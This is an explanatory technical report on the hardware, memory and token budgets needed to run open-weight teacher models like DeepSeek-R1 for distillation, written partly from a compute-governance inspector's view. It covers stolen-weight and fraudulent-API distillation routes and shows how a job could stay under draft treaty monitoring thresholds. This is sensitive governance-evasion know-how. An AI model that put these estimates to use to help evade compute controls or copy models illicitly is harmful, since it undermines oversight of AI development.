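# Hardware needed to run a frontier teacher model for generating distillation data

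## What a teacher model does and the three ways to get one

Distillation trains one AI model on the output of another. A strong model, the teacher, answers many questions, and a developer uses the answers as training data for a smaller model, the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models to get cheaper ones. A developer can also distil somebody else's model, and the hardware needed depends mostly on how the developer accesses it.

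DeepSeek's R1 is a well-documented example of a teacher model. The Chinese company released it in January 2025, together with six much smaller students. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The students started as Qwen and Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta publish for anyone to download, and had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that each student was fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, in two or three passes over the data. The students got no reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that had produced R1's own reasoning.

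The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved 47.0%. For a developer with a small model and a limited budget, training on a teacher's outputs was more effective than reinforcement learning.

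"Curated with R1" is a slightly loose description. About 600,000 of the samples contain reasoning, and these came from an intermediate version of R1. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek reused some of these from its earlier model, V3. The difference hardly affects a hardware estimate, because V3 and R1 have the same architecture and size.

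### One trace, from question to training example

A trace is one recorded teacher answer, including the written reasoning where available. DeepSeek-AI prints a mathematics trace in full. In the problem, positive numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

Software first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a model takes in and puts out. Each token is about three quarters of an English word. Mathematics questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning set average 122 tokens, so the prompt is short.

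The model then processes the tokens using its parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called the active parameters, for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its parameters sit in many separate blocks and a small routing component selects a few blocks for each token. The other 634 billion parameters still have to be in memory because the next token may use them.

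Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second, decode, the chips generate the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. The KV cache grows with every token of every answer in progress.

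In the example, the model's output starts with a geometric idea (each square root is the hypotenuse of a right triangle), then switches to calculus and reaches Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). Next comes a "wait" and a step-by-step recheck, which confirms the derivation. Factoring 289 then gives n = 12, and the output ends with a clean solution that omits the detours. DeepSeek keeps both the reasoning and the solution, and considers the rechecking much of the value because human-written solutions often leave it out.

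Generating a reasoning trace takes surprisingly little arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. For R1 that makes 74 billion FLOP per token, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ for a mathematics trace of average length, around 6,000 tokens. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed the whole trace would take less than half a second. Real decoding takes far longer than the FLOP count implies, because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters and cached results from memory.

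A node is one server, usually holding eight AI chips. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so an eight-chip node uses 192 GPU-hours a day. DeepSeek says creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1 as a whole, and cost $10,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

DeepSeek had the teacher answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, a method called rejection sampling. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer, here 12. For code, it can run the submitted program against test cases. These checks take time but use none of the AI chips' memory. When no simple rule could determine whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek used V3 to assess it against the reference. This saves human labour but adds a second 671-billion-parameter model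 to the hardware requirements. DeepSeek also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, so the teacher wrote more than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek kept.

The teacher's finished output is a text file. One trace of 6,000 tokens takes up about 25 kilobytes, and the full set would fit on a memory stick, so the student can be trained months later, on other machines or in another country. During training, the student receives the question, and the software adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the trace more probable. DeepSeek's recipe for the six students needed only the text. Some other methods need more from the teacher, such as its probabilities for every possible next token, or live grading of the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes this use of its Claude models for grading to DeepSeek.

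### Who owns the machines, and who sees the questions

DeepSeek owned its teacher. Anyone else has three ways to get one.

The easiest way to get a teacher model is through an API, a paid connection through which a customer's software sends prompts to a provider's model and gets text back. The provider owns or rents the chips, so the customer needs none to collect traces. However, the provider and any reseller in between can see every prompt and answer. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could investigate because the traffic ran through its own service.

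An API may also be the only way to use the strongest models, because their developers do not publish the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one case involving the company's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos, and that case was illicit distillation.

Anthropic argues from the API campaigns that distillation at scale still takes advanced chips, so export controls on chips limit it too. This is only partly convincing, because on the API route the teacher runs on the provider's chips, which export controls do not take away. The distiller needs its own chips for the student, but not many for a recipe like DeepSeek's. The argument is stronger for campaigns that feed large reinforcement-learning runs, which Anthropic says was the purpose of some of the traffic. Anthropic also has a stake in the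 argument, because it supports export controls and the campaigns targeted its models.

The developer of an open-weights teacher publishes its parameters, and anyone may download and run them. DeepSeek did this with R1, under a licence that allows almost any use. Whoever runs the model must buy or rent the hardware, but gets much better privacy. If the operators own the machines, only they see the prompts. A cloud company that rents out machines knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but it does not ordinarily read the output.

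This route works in practice. Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing models, released 350,000 verified traces distilled from R1 as part of *Open R1*, its project to reproduce DeepSeek's results in public. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's own student of that size, although it did somewhat worse on an easier mathematics test (89.0 against 93.5). So a group outside DeepSeek got roughly the same student from fewer than half as many samples. Hugging Face set up its training commands for a single node of eight H100s. The choice of teacher is limited to published models.

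The third route is to run secret weights stolen from the company that built the model. The hardware question is much the same as for open weights. The thief, or whoever receives the weights, must own or rent the machines, and the company sees none of the queries. But an outside analyst has to guess at the model's size and the software that runs it efficiently, because neither has been published. The company may also notice the theft, even without seeing any queries.

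### Why limits on computing tend to miss the teacher

Most proposals to limit AI computing aim at large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, and each of the four prohibits training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest of these, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would also require approval and monitoring for any training run above 10²² FLOP.

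The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Generating answers does not change the teacher's parameters, so it does not count, whatever the amount. Even if it did, DeepSeek's finished samples total about 4.3 billion tokens, which at 74 billion FLOP per token is roughly 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about a thirtieth of the monitoring threshold. DeepSeek would have had to discard about thirty answers for every one it kept to reach the threshold. Training the student does count, but at the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, three passes over the data with the 70-billion-parameter student take about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the threshold. Scher and colleagues put the training of R1 itself at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would have banned that training run, but it would not have required DeepSeek to report generating data with R1 or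 training the students on it.

Scher and colleagues made this choice knowingly. They write that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive, and they accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. Whether this leaves a serious gap depends on what the limit is for. If the aim is to keep anyone from going beyond today's best models, a student that roughly catches up with an existing teacher is a minor problem, though Hugging Face reports that a 32-billion-parameter student could outperform R1 itself on a set of olympiad programming problems. If the aim is to stop existing abilities from spreading, or to hold a rival back, the gap is serious because distillation gets around the limit.

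Limits on machines work better than limits on training runs because they apply to chips whatever the chips are used for. The same draft treaty would move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, into a declared and monitored facility. Two ordinary H100 nodes are exactly at both limits, so they would be exempt. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's large cluster, their sixteen chips would take thirteen days to supply the 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used. Two nodes would probably be less efficient, but even at a fifth of that efficiency the work would take only about two months. Inside a monitored facility, running old models is permitted, so an inspector would have to distinguish the production of training data from ordinary customer service.

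The other machine limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list are much looser. Two proposals would start licensing at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes the 10¹⁸ figure, though it would put the running of AI models, as well as their training, under an international agency.

The European Union's written rules go further. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press account, a company estimating its model's training compute must include the compute used to generate synthetic data. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), adds that a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the original model. On that reading, a student of R1 would have to count R1's 4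 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that alone would not put it over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. The rule also relies on companies to declare their totals, and a developer that used someone else's API may not know how much compute went into training the teacher.

An inspector who cannot rely on a training threshold has to estimate the teacher's hardware directly, in steps that each depend on the one before. The first step is to estimate how many tokens the teacher must write, including answers that fail the check. The second is to work out how much memory the parameters and the KV cache need, which sets the smallest machine that can do the job. The inspector can then use that machine's speed to convert tokens into GPU-hours, and GPU-hours into days, money and electricity. The last step is to judge who would notice, since two nodes in an office for a month and a thousand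 chips in a data centre for an afternoon may produce the same file but leave very different signs.

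## How many traces and tokens the job takes

The size of the job is the number of questions, times the number of answers the teacher generates for each, times the average length of an answer. Public datasets give fairly good figures for all three when the answers are reasoning traces. The figures for agents, which use tools over many turns, vary far more.

### The size of published reasoning sets

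*DeepSeek-R1* gives the most useful breakdown. DeepSeek's final set holds 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. The 211,129 code samples are the longest, averaging 7,436 tokens, and the 395,285 mathematics samples average 6,094. The 177,812 general samples average only 1,420 tokens. They make up 22% of the samples but 6% of the tokens, so counting only the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples gives almost the same token total.

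Hugging Face released its first large set, OpenR1-Math-220k, in February 2025. R1 wrote 800,000 answers to 400,000 mathematics problems, and filtering left 220,000 problems with at least one correct answer. The number in the name refers to problems, some of which have more than one good trace. The later set, Mixture-of-Thoughts, has 350,000 verified traces and produced a student about as good as DeepSeek's. That student needed fewer traces partly because Hugging Face made five passes over the data, which takes no extra work from the teacher, while DeepSeek made two or three. Counting repeats, each student trained on about two million examples.

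Trace length depends heavily on the questions. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected 283,335 correct traces from Qwen3.5-397B, an Alibaba model with 17 billion active parameters. Traces averaged 604 tokens for simple arithmetic, 1,689 for school mathematics, 3,427 for algebra, between 2,015 and 3,569 for the three main medical sets, and 6,923 for graduate-level science. Most of the questions were fairly easy, so the whole set comes to only about 0.7 billion tokens, a sixth of DeepSeek's total.

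Trace length also depends on the teacher. Griot and colleagues put the same questions to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI. It answered almost as many correctly (281,911) with less than half the tokens, about 0.3 billion. In all seven set-ups they tried, students trained on the shorter traces did at least as well as students trained on the longer ones, so a high token count is weak evidence that the student will be good.

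Shortening the traces afterwards doesn't reduce the teacher's work, because the teacher has already written them in full. When Griot and colleagues had a second model compress the traces, the students trained faster but scored lower.

### What more data buys

In early 2025 several groups got surprisingly good results with very small training sets. According to Hugging Face, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on s1K, a set of 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. The LIMO paper, which used 817 examples, suggests that a model that already knows the mathematics needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. At 10,000 tokens per trace, 1,000 traces come to about 10 million tokens, which is a trivial amount of work on any of the three routes.

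Larger training sets still produce better students. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 controlled experiments, all with a 7-billion-parameter student. Scores rose as they increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600, with no sign of levelling off. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples. The student trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, against 42.9 for DeepSeek's own student of the same size.

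The project's successive releases show the same trend over a wider range. The student solved 14.3% of AIME 2024 with 17,000 traces, 29.3% with 114,000, 60.7% with a million, and 69.0% with 1.2 million. These figures overstate the effect of dataset size because the team also changed the questions between releases. For the last release it also changed the teacher, and the score rose about eight points with only a fifth more data.

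The new teacher was QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model with a twentieth of R1's parameters. It scored lower than R1 on several tests, but its traces produced better students in experiments by Guha and colleagues. So an inspector cannot assume that a distiller needs the largest model available. The number of traces is easier to predict, because anyone who wants the best student has good reason to collect at least several hundred thousand.

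### Answers that nobody keeps

Published dataset sizes usually include only the traces that survived filtering, but the hardware has to generate the rejected ones too. If a fraction p of the answers passes the check, the teacher generates 1/p answers for each one kept. At a pass rate of 25%, 800,000 finished traces would take 3.2 million attempts. DeepSeek does not say how many answers it sampled per question.

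Hugging Face generated two answers per problem, sometimes four, and an automatic checker found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. Some of the failures occurred because reference answers were missing or unreadable. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, reviewed part of the rejected material and recovered 28,000 problems. The best student was trained on a subset of 94,000 problems. Counting answers to all the problems, including those left out, Hugging Face generated more than eight answers for each problem in that subset.

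Retrying only the failed questions wastes fewer traces. Griot and colleagues stopped running each question once the teacher got it right and retried the rest up to a fixed limit. About 91% of some 311,000 questions ended up with a correct trace, but the share was 68% for graduate-level science questions, so harder material still wastes more traces.

Checking the answers may not be worthwhile. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied various filters, and trained on 31,600 from each filtered set. For mathematics, no filter beat random selection, which gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for checking by a GPT model. They dropped filtering and used all sixteen answers to each question. At that rate, 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions. However, the experiments used one small student, and DeepSeek and Hugging Face both filtered, so an analyst should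 allow for either practice.

This recipe also uses tokens before the teacher starts. To find hard mathematics questions, the team had a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the candidates and kept the questions with the longest answers. They started from three million candidates for the final set.

Length caps are the other source of waste, because an answer cut off at the cap uses its whole token allowance and yields nothing. Hugging Face capped R1 at 16,000 tokens per answer. Only 75% of the problems could be solved in under 8,000 tokens, and most of the rest needed the full 16,000. A lower cap would save tokens but lose answers to the hardest problems, which are often the most useful for training.

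These figures give a rough upper limit for the average length. If three quarters of the answers take at most 8,000 tokens and one quarter take 16,000, the average is at most 0.75 × 8,000 + 0.25 × 16,000 = 10,000 tokens. The 16,000-token answers would make up at least 40% of all tokens.

A reasonable standard job is therefore 800,000 generated answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens. Hugging Face's run produced at most about that many. The total would also cover the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek kept, plus almost as many discarded ones. A distiller with a low pass rate could easily need several times more, and one who asks easy questions might need a tenth as many.

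A company that trained its own teacher by reinforcement learning can need almost no extra generation, because the training already produced millions of answers. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, used 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million. Developers normally throw these answers away and generate new ones for the student. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) reused such answers instead, choosing training examples by how often the teacher had solved each question and the probability the teacher assigned to each answer. On mathematics and coding tests, the resulting students matched ordinary distillation on average, while careless reuse did worse. Only the teacher's developer and anyone given the saved answers can use this method.

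### Agent trajectories

An agent trajectory starts with a task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The teacher issues a command, software runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the teacher issues the next command. The recorded text includes the tools' output, most of which the teacher did not write. Estimates of trajectory length should therefore give both the total number of tokens and the number the teacher generated.

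*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the trajectories and tokens in a large collection of coding and search work. The trajectories came from real users' tasks, not a distillation run, but they show how long such work gets. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) keeps its trajectories short by using only the shortest successful one for each coding task. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) covers general tool use and averages only six tool calls per trajectory.

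| Set | Trajectories | Average tokens, all text | Average tokens written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, coding | 127,153 | 82,600 | 18,600 |
| Peng and colleagues, search | 159,017 | 65,900 | 6,500 |
| *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, coding | 35,140 | 36,700 | 8,800 |
| *Davinci-Tool*, general tool use | 30,395 | 13,100 | not given |

Trajectory lengths vary widely around these averages. Half of the Davinci-Tool trajectories have fewer than 9,300 tokens, but the longest has 1.26 million. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a training mix with 39.4 billion tokens of agent traces. In an early snapshot of 859,176 trajectories, 17% consist of a single turn and about a third have more than 20. A count of trajectories is little help in estimating hardware needs unless the analyst also knows what kind of task they record.

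A second large set of coding trajectories supports the higher figures. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) released 207,489 trajectories from two open-weights teachers, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Depending on the teacher and the agent software, the average trajectory had 58 to 131 turns, with 234 to 313 model-written tokens per turn. The teacher therefore wrote 18,000 to 31,000 tokens per trajectory on average, two to three times the length of a trace in the standard job.

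Failed attempts also use more compute, because each one can run commands for an hour before it fails. Only 65,244 of the trajectories that Ahmad and colleagues released, or 31%, fixed the problem (their stated rate of 40.6% does not match these counts). At that rate, a distiller who kept only successes would have to generate more than three trajectories for each one kept. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) describes a stricter method for questions about code, with four attempts per task of up to 250 turns each and a second model that checks whether the answer meets every essential requirement. One version of the resulting training set also drops anything over 256,000 tokens.

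Long conversations create additional prefill work. The KV cache has to cover the whole conversation so far before the teacher can write its next command. If the cache from the previous turn is still in memory, the chips only need to process the new tool output. But a test suite may run for several minutes, and the server may delete the cache during that time to free memory for other trajectories. It must then prefill the entire conversation again.

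If a trajectory grows evenly to 80,000 tokens over 50 turns, the chips process 80,000 tokens with perfect caching, because they process each token only once. Without caching, they process an average of about 40,000 tokens at each turn, or about 2 million in all, 25 times as many.

Some searches outgrow the model's context window, the maximum length of text it can handle at once. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes searches with hundreds of tool calls, in which software has the model summarise the conversation whenever it gets too long. Each summary requires another call with the complete history as input. Because the summary replaces the old text, the server also has to build a new cache for what follows.

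### From tokens to arithmetic

The rule of thumb of two FLOP per active parameter per token gives a formula for the whole job:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

The factor of two stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Prompt tokens and answer tokens count equally. For the standard job with R1 as the teacher, this gives

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, needs about six FLOP per active parameter per token, because the software must also work out how to adjust each parameter. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

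6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining took about 5,500 times as much arithmetic as the standard job, because it processed 1,850 times as many tokens and used three times as much arithmetic on each. No plausible error in the number of traces would make the job more than a small fraction of pretraining. Even if a distiller threw away nine answers out of ten and had to generate 80 billion tokens, the work would be less than 0.2% of pretraining.

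The formula becomes less accurate as the text gets longer because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. R1 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and its published dimensions imply that the comparison takes roughly 5 million FLOP per earlier token. At about 15,000 earlier tokens, attention takes as much computation as all the active parameters.

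In a 10,000-token trace, a token has an average of 5,000 others before it, so attention adds about a third and the standard job rises to 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The real figure may be higher, because serving software often rearranges the attention calculation during decoding to fetch less data from memory. This roughly triples the arithmetic for attention and would bring the job to around 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The simple formula is good enough for comparisons with training runs, where the gap is a factor of thousands.

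The formula is much less reliable for agents. Suppose a distiller wants 200,000 coding trajectories of 80,000 tokens each, of which the teacher writes 20,000. That makes 16 billion tokens, twice the standard job. With R1 as the teacher and perfect caching, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Attention over an average of 40,000 earlier tokens would raise this to about 4 × 10²¹. Without caching, the chips would process 400 billion tokens, and the formula would give 3 × 10²² FLOP before counting attention. That is about 1% of the base model's pretraining compute, and keeping only successful trajectories could triple it.

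R1 would be an odd choice for this work because DeepSeek warns that its mostly single-turn training data may limit the model in longer conversations. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the teachers Ahmad and colleagues used, has only 10 billion active parameters. By the formula, generating the same 200,000 trajectories with Qwen3.5-122B and perfect caching would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about half as much as the standard job with R1.

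The total is also a poor guide to how long the chips would be busy. Of the 16 billion tokens in the agent job, the teacher generates only 4 billion, half as many as in the standard job. The other 12 billion go through prefill, which uses the chips much more efficiently. To estimate machine time, we therefore have to count the two kinds of token separately and, for agents, also estimate how often the server can reuse its cache.

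## Open-weight teachers and the memory they need

An inspector needs to know which machines can hold the teacher in memory before converting tokens into machine time. This depends on which teacher is used, since the main open-weights models of late 2026 differ in size by a factor of about 24, and the biggest is not always the best choice.

### The main open models of late 2026

The largest is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. *Kimi K3*, a profile by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also lists 2.8 trillion parameters,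 so the two models should need the same memory if Moonshot kept K3's number format.

DeepSeek's current flagship, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters. According to SemiAnalysis, the model card lists 1.6 trillion total parameters for the preview version and 1.7 trillion for the August 2026 version. NVIDIA (2026) lists 1.65 trillion for the August version. These differences are too small to change which machine can run the model.

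Memory also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each parameter. Developers traditionally used 16 bits, or two bytes, but quantization reduces that number. A billion parameters take up one gigabyte at eight bits and about half that at four.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Published precision | Weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 37 | 8 bits | 671 |
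| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,650 | 49 | mostly 4 bits | about 890 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | mostly 4 bits | about 160 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | mostly 4 bits | about 1,560 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 | 40 | 16 bits | 1,488 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 397 | 17 | 16 bits | 794 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 117 | 5 | mostly 4 bits | about 65 |

Each memory figure, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bytes per parameter. The four-bit models need slightly more than half a gigabyte per billion parameters because each small group of parameters shares an extra scaling number and developers leave some layers at higher precision. DeepSeek says V4-Pro's expert blocks use four bits and most of the rest uses eight. It therefore needs only a third more memory than R1, even though it has about two and a half times as many parameters.

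A distiller who prefers a European model could use Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral published the weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At eight bits per parameter, they would take up about 1,000 GB.

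### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight teachers lag somewhat behind the best models available through an API. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, the group found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

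The gap between the best open model and the leader shrinks and widens with each release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five points on Epoch's index on 1 September, and at three points on a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

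Tests of particular skills tend to show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model, and about 7 months on a visual test using photos of furniture assembly. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about 8 months behind the leading American models.

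Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well a teacher will answer a distiller's own questions. The developers' own comparisons are the most flattering, and developers choose which tests to publish. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%).

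A lag of four to ten months matters less if the student will be much weaker than either teacher. A distiller can also run better teachers on existing hardware as they come out. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same number of parameters as R1, so anyone with a machine for R1 could switch to V3.2 without buying anything. Epoch AI scores V3.2 at 146.5, against 142.2 for the May 2025 version of R1.

### Weaker models that teach better

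The strongest model that fits in memory may not produce the best student. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 is the stronger model. QwQ-32B takes up about 65 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on a single H100, while R1 needs a whole node.

In the experiments by Griot and colleagues, too, the teacher with the lower Epoch AI score produced students that did as well or better. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120B at 140.8 and Qwen3.5-397B at 146.1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student averaged 75.4% after full training on the gpt-oss traces and 71.5% after full training on the Qwen traces. A 20-billion-parameter student averaged 84.4% and 81.5%, respectively, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 86.6% with either teacher.

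The test may slightly favour gpt-oss because Griot and colleagues cut off the students' answers at 8,192 tokens, and students tend to copy their teacher's length. Students trained on full traces hit the limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions. The Llama student and a very small Qwen student hit it most often, when trained on the wordier Qwen teacher's traces. Those two students also gave gpt-oss its largest leads, so a higher limit might narrow the difference. It would be unlikely to turn Qwen's five-point deficit on the index into a clear advantage.

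Both studies used fairly small students and mostly questions with short, checkable answers. Stronger teachers should have a real advantage in agent work, because a distiller who keeps only successful trajectories needs a teacher that can finish the task. But for ordinary reasoning traces, an inspector who searches only for machines big enough to run R1 could easily miss a competent distiller with one or two chips.

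### Fitting R1 into a node

R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB at one byte each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a node of eight has 640 GB and cannot hold the model. The H200 is essentially the same chip with 141 GB, so a node of eight has 1,128 GB, which is enough. Two H100 nodes have 1,280 GB and can also hold R1, but their chips must exchange data over the slower network between nodes.

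Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have more memory. A node of eight B200s has about 1,440 GB, and a node of eight B300s has about 2,100 GB. R1 takes up less than half of the B200 node's memory.

At four bits, R1 would in theory need 336 GB, but the scaling factors and the layers left at higher precision bring it to about 400 GB. That fits on eight H100s or four H200s. Blackwell chips can do arithmetic directly on four-bit numbers, but on these older chips the software has to convert the parameters to a longer format just before using them.

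Four-bit quantization reduces R1's quality only slightly. In 2025 Nvidia compared a four-bit R1 with the eight-bit original. Both scored 80.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. The four-bit version scored 69.2% on graduate-level science, against 69.7% for the original, and 94.2% on MATH-500, an easier mathematics set, against 95.4%. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also found little loss at four bits. A three-bit method that gave the more sensitive layers extra precision did about as well as four-bit quantization on most tasks, and clearly better than a standard three-bit version.

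A distiller can tolerate small losses in quality more easily than a company serving customers. If the distiller checks the answers, a slightly worse teacher mainly lowers the pass rate, so the distiller needs a few more attempts. Four-bit R1 on a single H100 node is therefore a realistic teacher, and an inspector should not clear a site just because its nodes have less than 671 GB of memory.

### Room for answers in progress

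Most of the memory needed beyond the weights is for the KV cache. The number of answers that fit in the cache at once largely determines how fast the machine can generate text.

In a conventional design, each attention head in each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. With R1's 61 layers and 128 heads, 128 numbers per list and two bytes per number, that would come to

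2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 4 million bytes per token.

A single answer of 16,000 tokens would need 64 GB, most of an H100's memory.

DeepSeek avoided this with a design called multi-head latent attention. Each layer stores one compressed list of 512 numbers, which all 128 heads share, and another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. The cache is then

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token,

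or about 70 kilobytes, 57 times less. A 16,000-token answer needs 1.12 GB.

Serving software also needs working space, so a common setting leaves 10% of the memory free. On eight H200s, the other 90% is 1,015 GB. After the weights are loaded, 344 GB remains for the cache, enough for 306 answers of 16,000 tokens if the software spreads them evenly over the chips.

Far fewer answers fit in memory when the software splits every layer across the eight chips, which is a common way of dividing the work. Each chip then handles sixteen of the 128 heads. R1's heads all read the same compressed list, so every chip needs a full copy of the cache. In a conventional model, each head has its own keys and values, so splitting the heads divides the cache too. Each chip has 43 GB left for R1's cache, which is enough for 38 answers, and all eight chips hold the same 38.

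A better arrangement assigns each answer to a single chip and splits only the expert blocks across chips. Each chip must then hold all of R1's attention parameters, about 11 GB, instead of an eighth of them. This leaves around 33 GB per chip, enough for the node to handle about 230 different answers at once. An analyst who knows only the hardware could therefore misjudge the number of simultaneous answers by a factor of six.

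| Eight-chip node | Precision of R1 | Left for the cache (GB) | Answers if every chip has a copy | Answers if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 bits | does not fit | – | – |
| H100 | 4 bits | 176 | 19 | 156 |
| H200 | 8 bits | 344 | 38 | 306 |
| H200 | 4 bits | 615 | 68 | 547 |
| B200 | 8 bits | 625 | 69 | 555 |
| B200 | 4 bits | 896 | 99 | 796 |

The last column is an upper limit for answers that have all reached 16,000 tokens, because it leaves out the extra copies of the attention parameters. More answers fit in practice, since modern serving software gives an answer more memory only as it grows. With the mix of lengths assumed for the standard job, the average answer in progress has about 5,600 tokens in the cache, so nearly three times as many fit. Storing the cache at eight bits would roughly double the number again.

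Agent trajectories use up the space much faster. An 80,000-token trajectory needs 5.6 GB. Eight H200s can hold seven such trajectories if every chip keeps a copy of the cache, or about 60 if the software splits the cache evenly across the chips.

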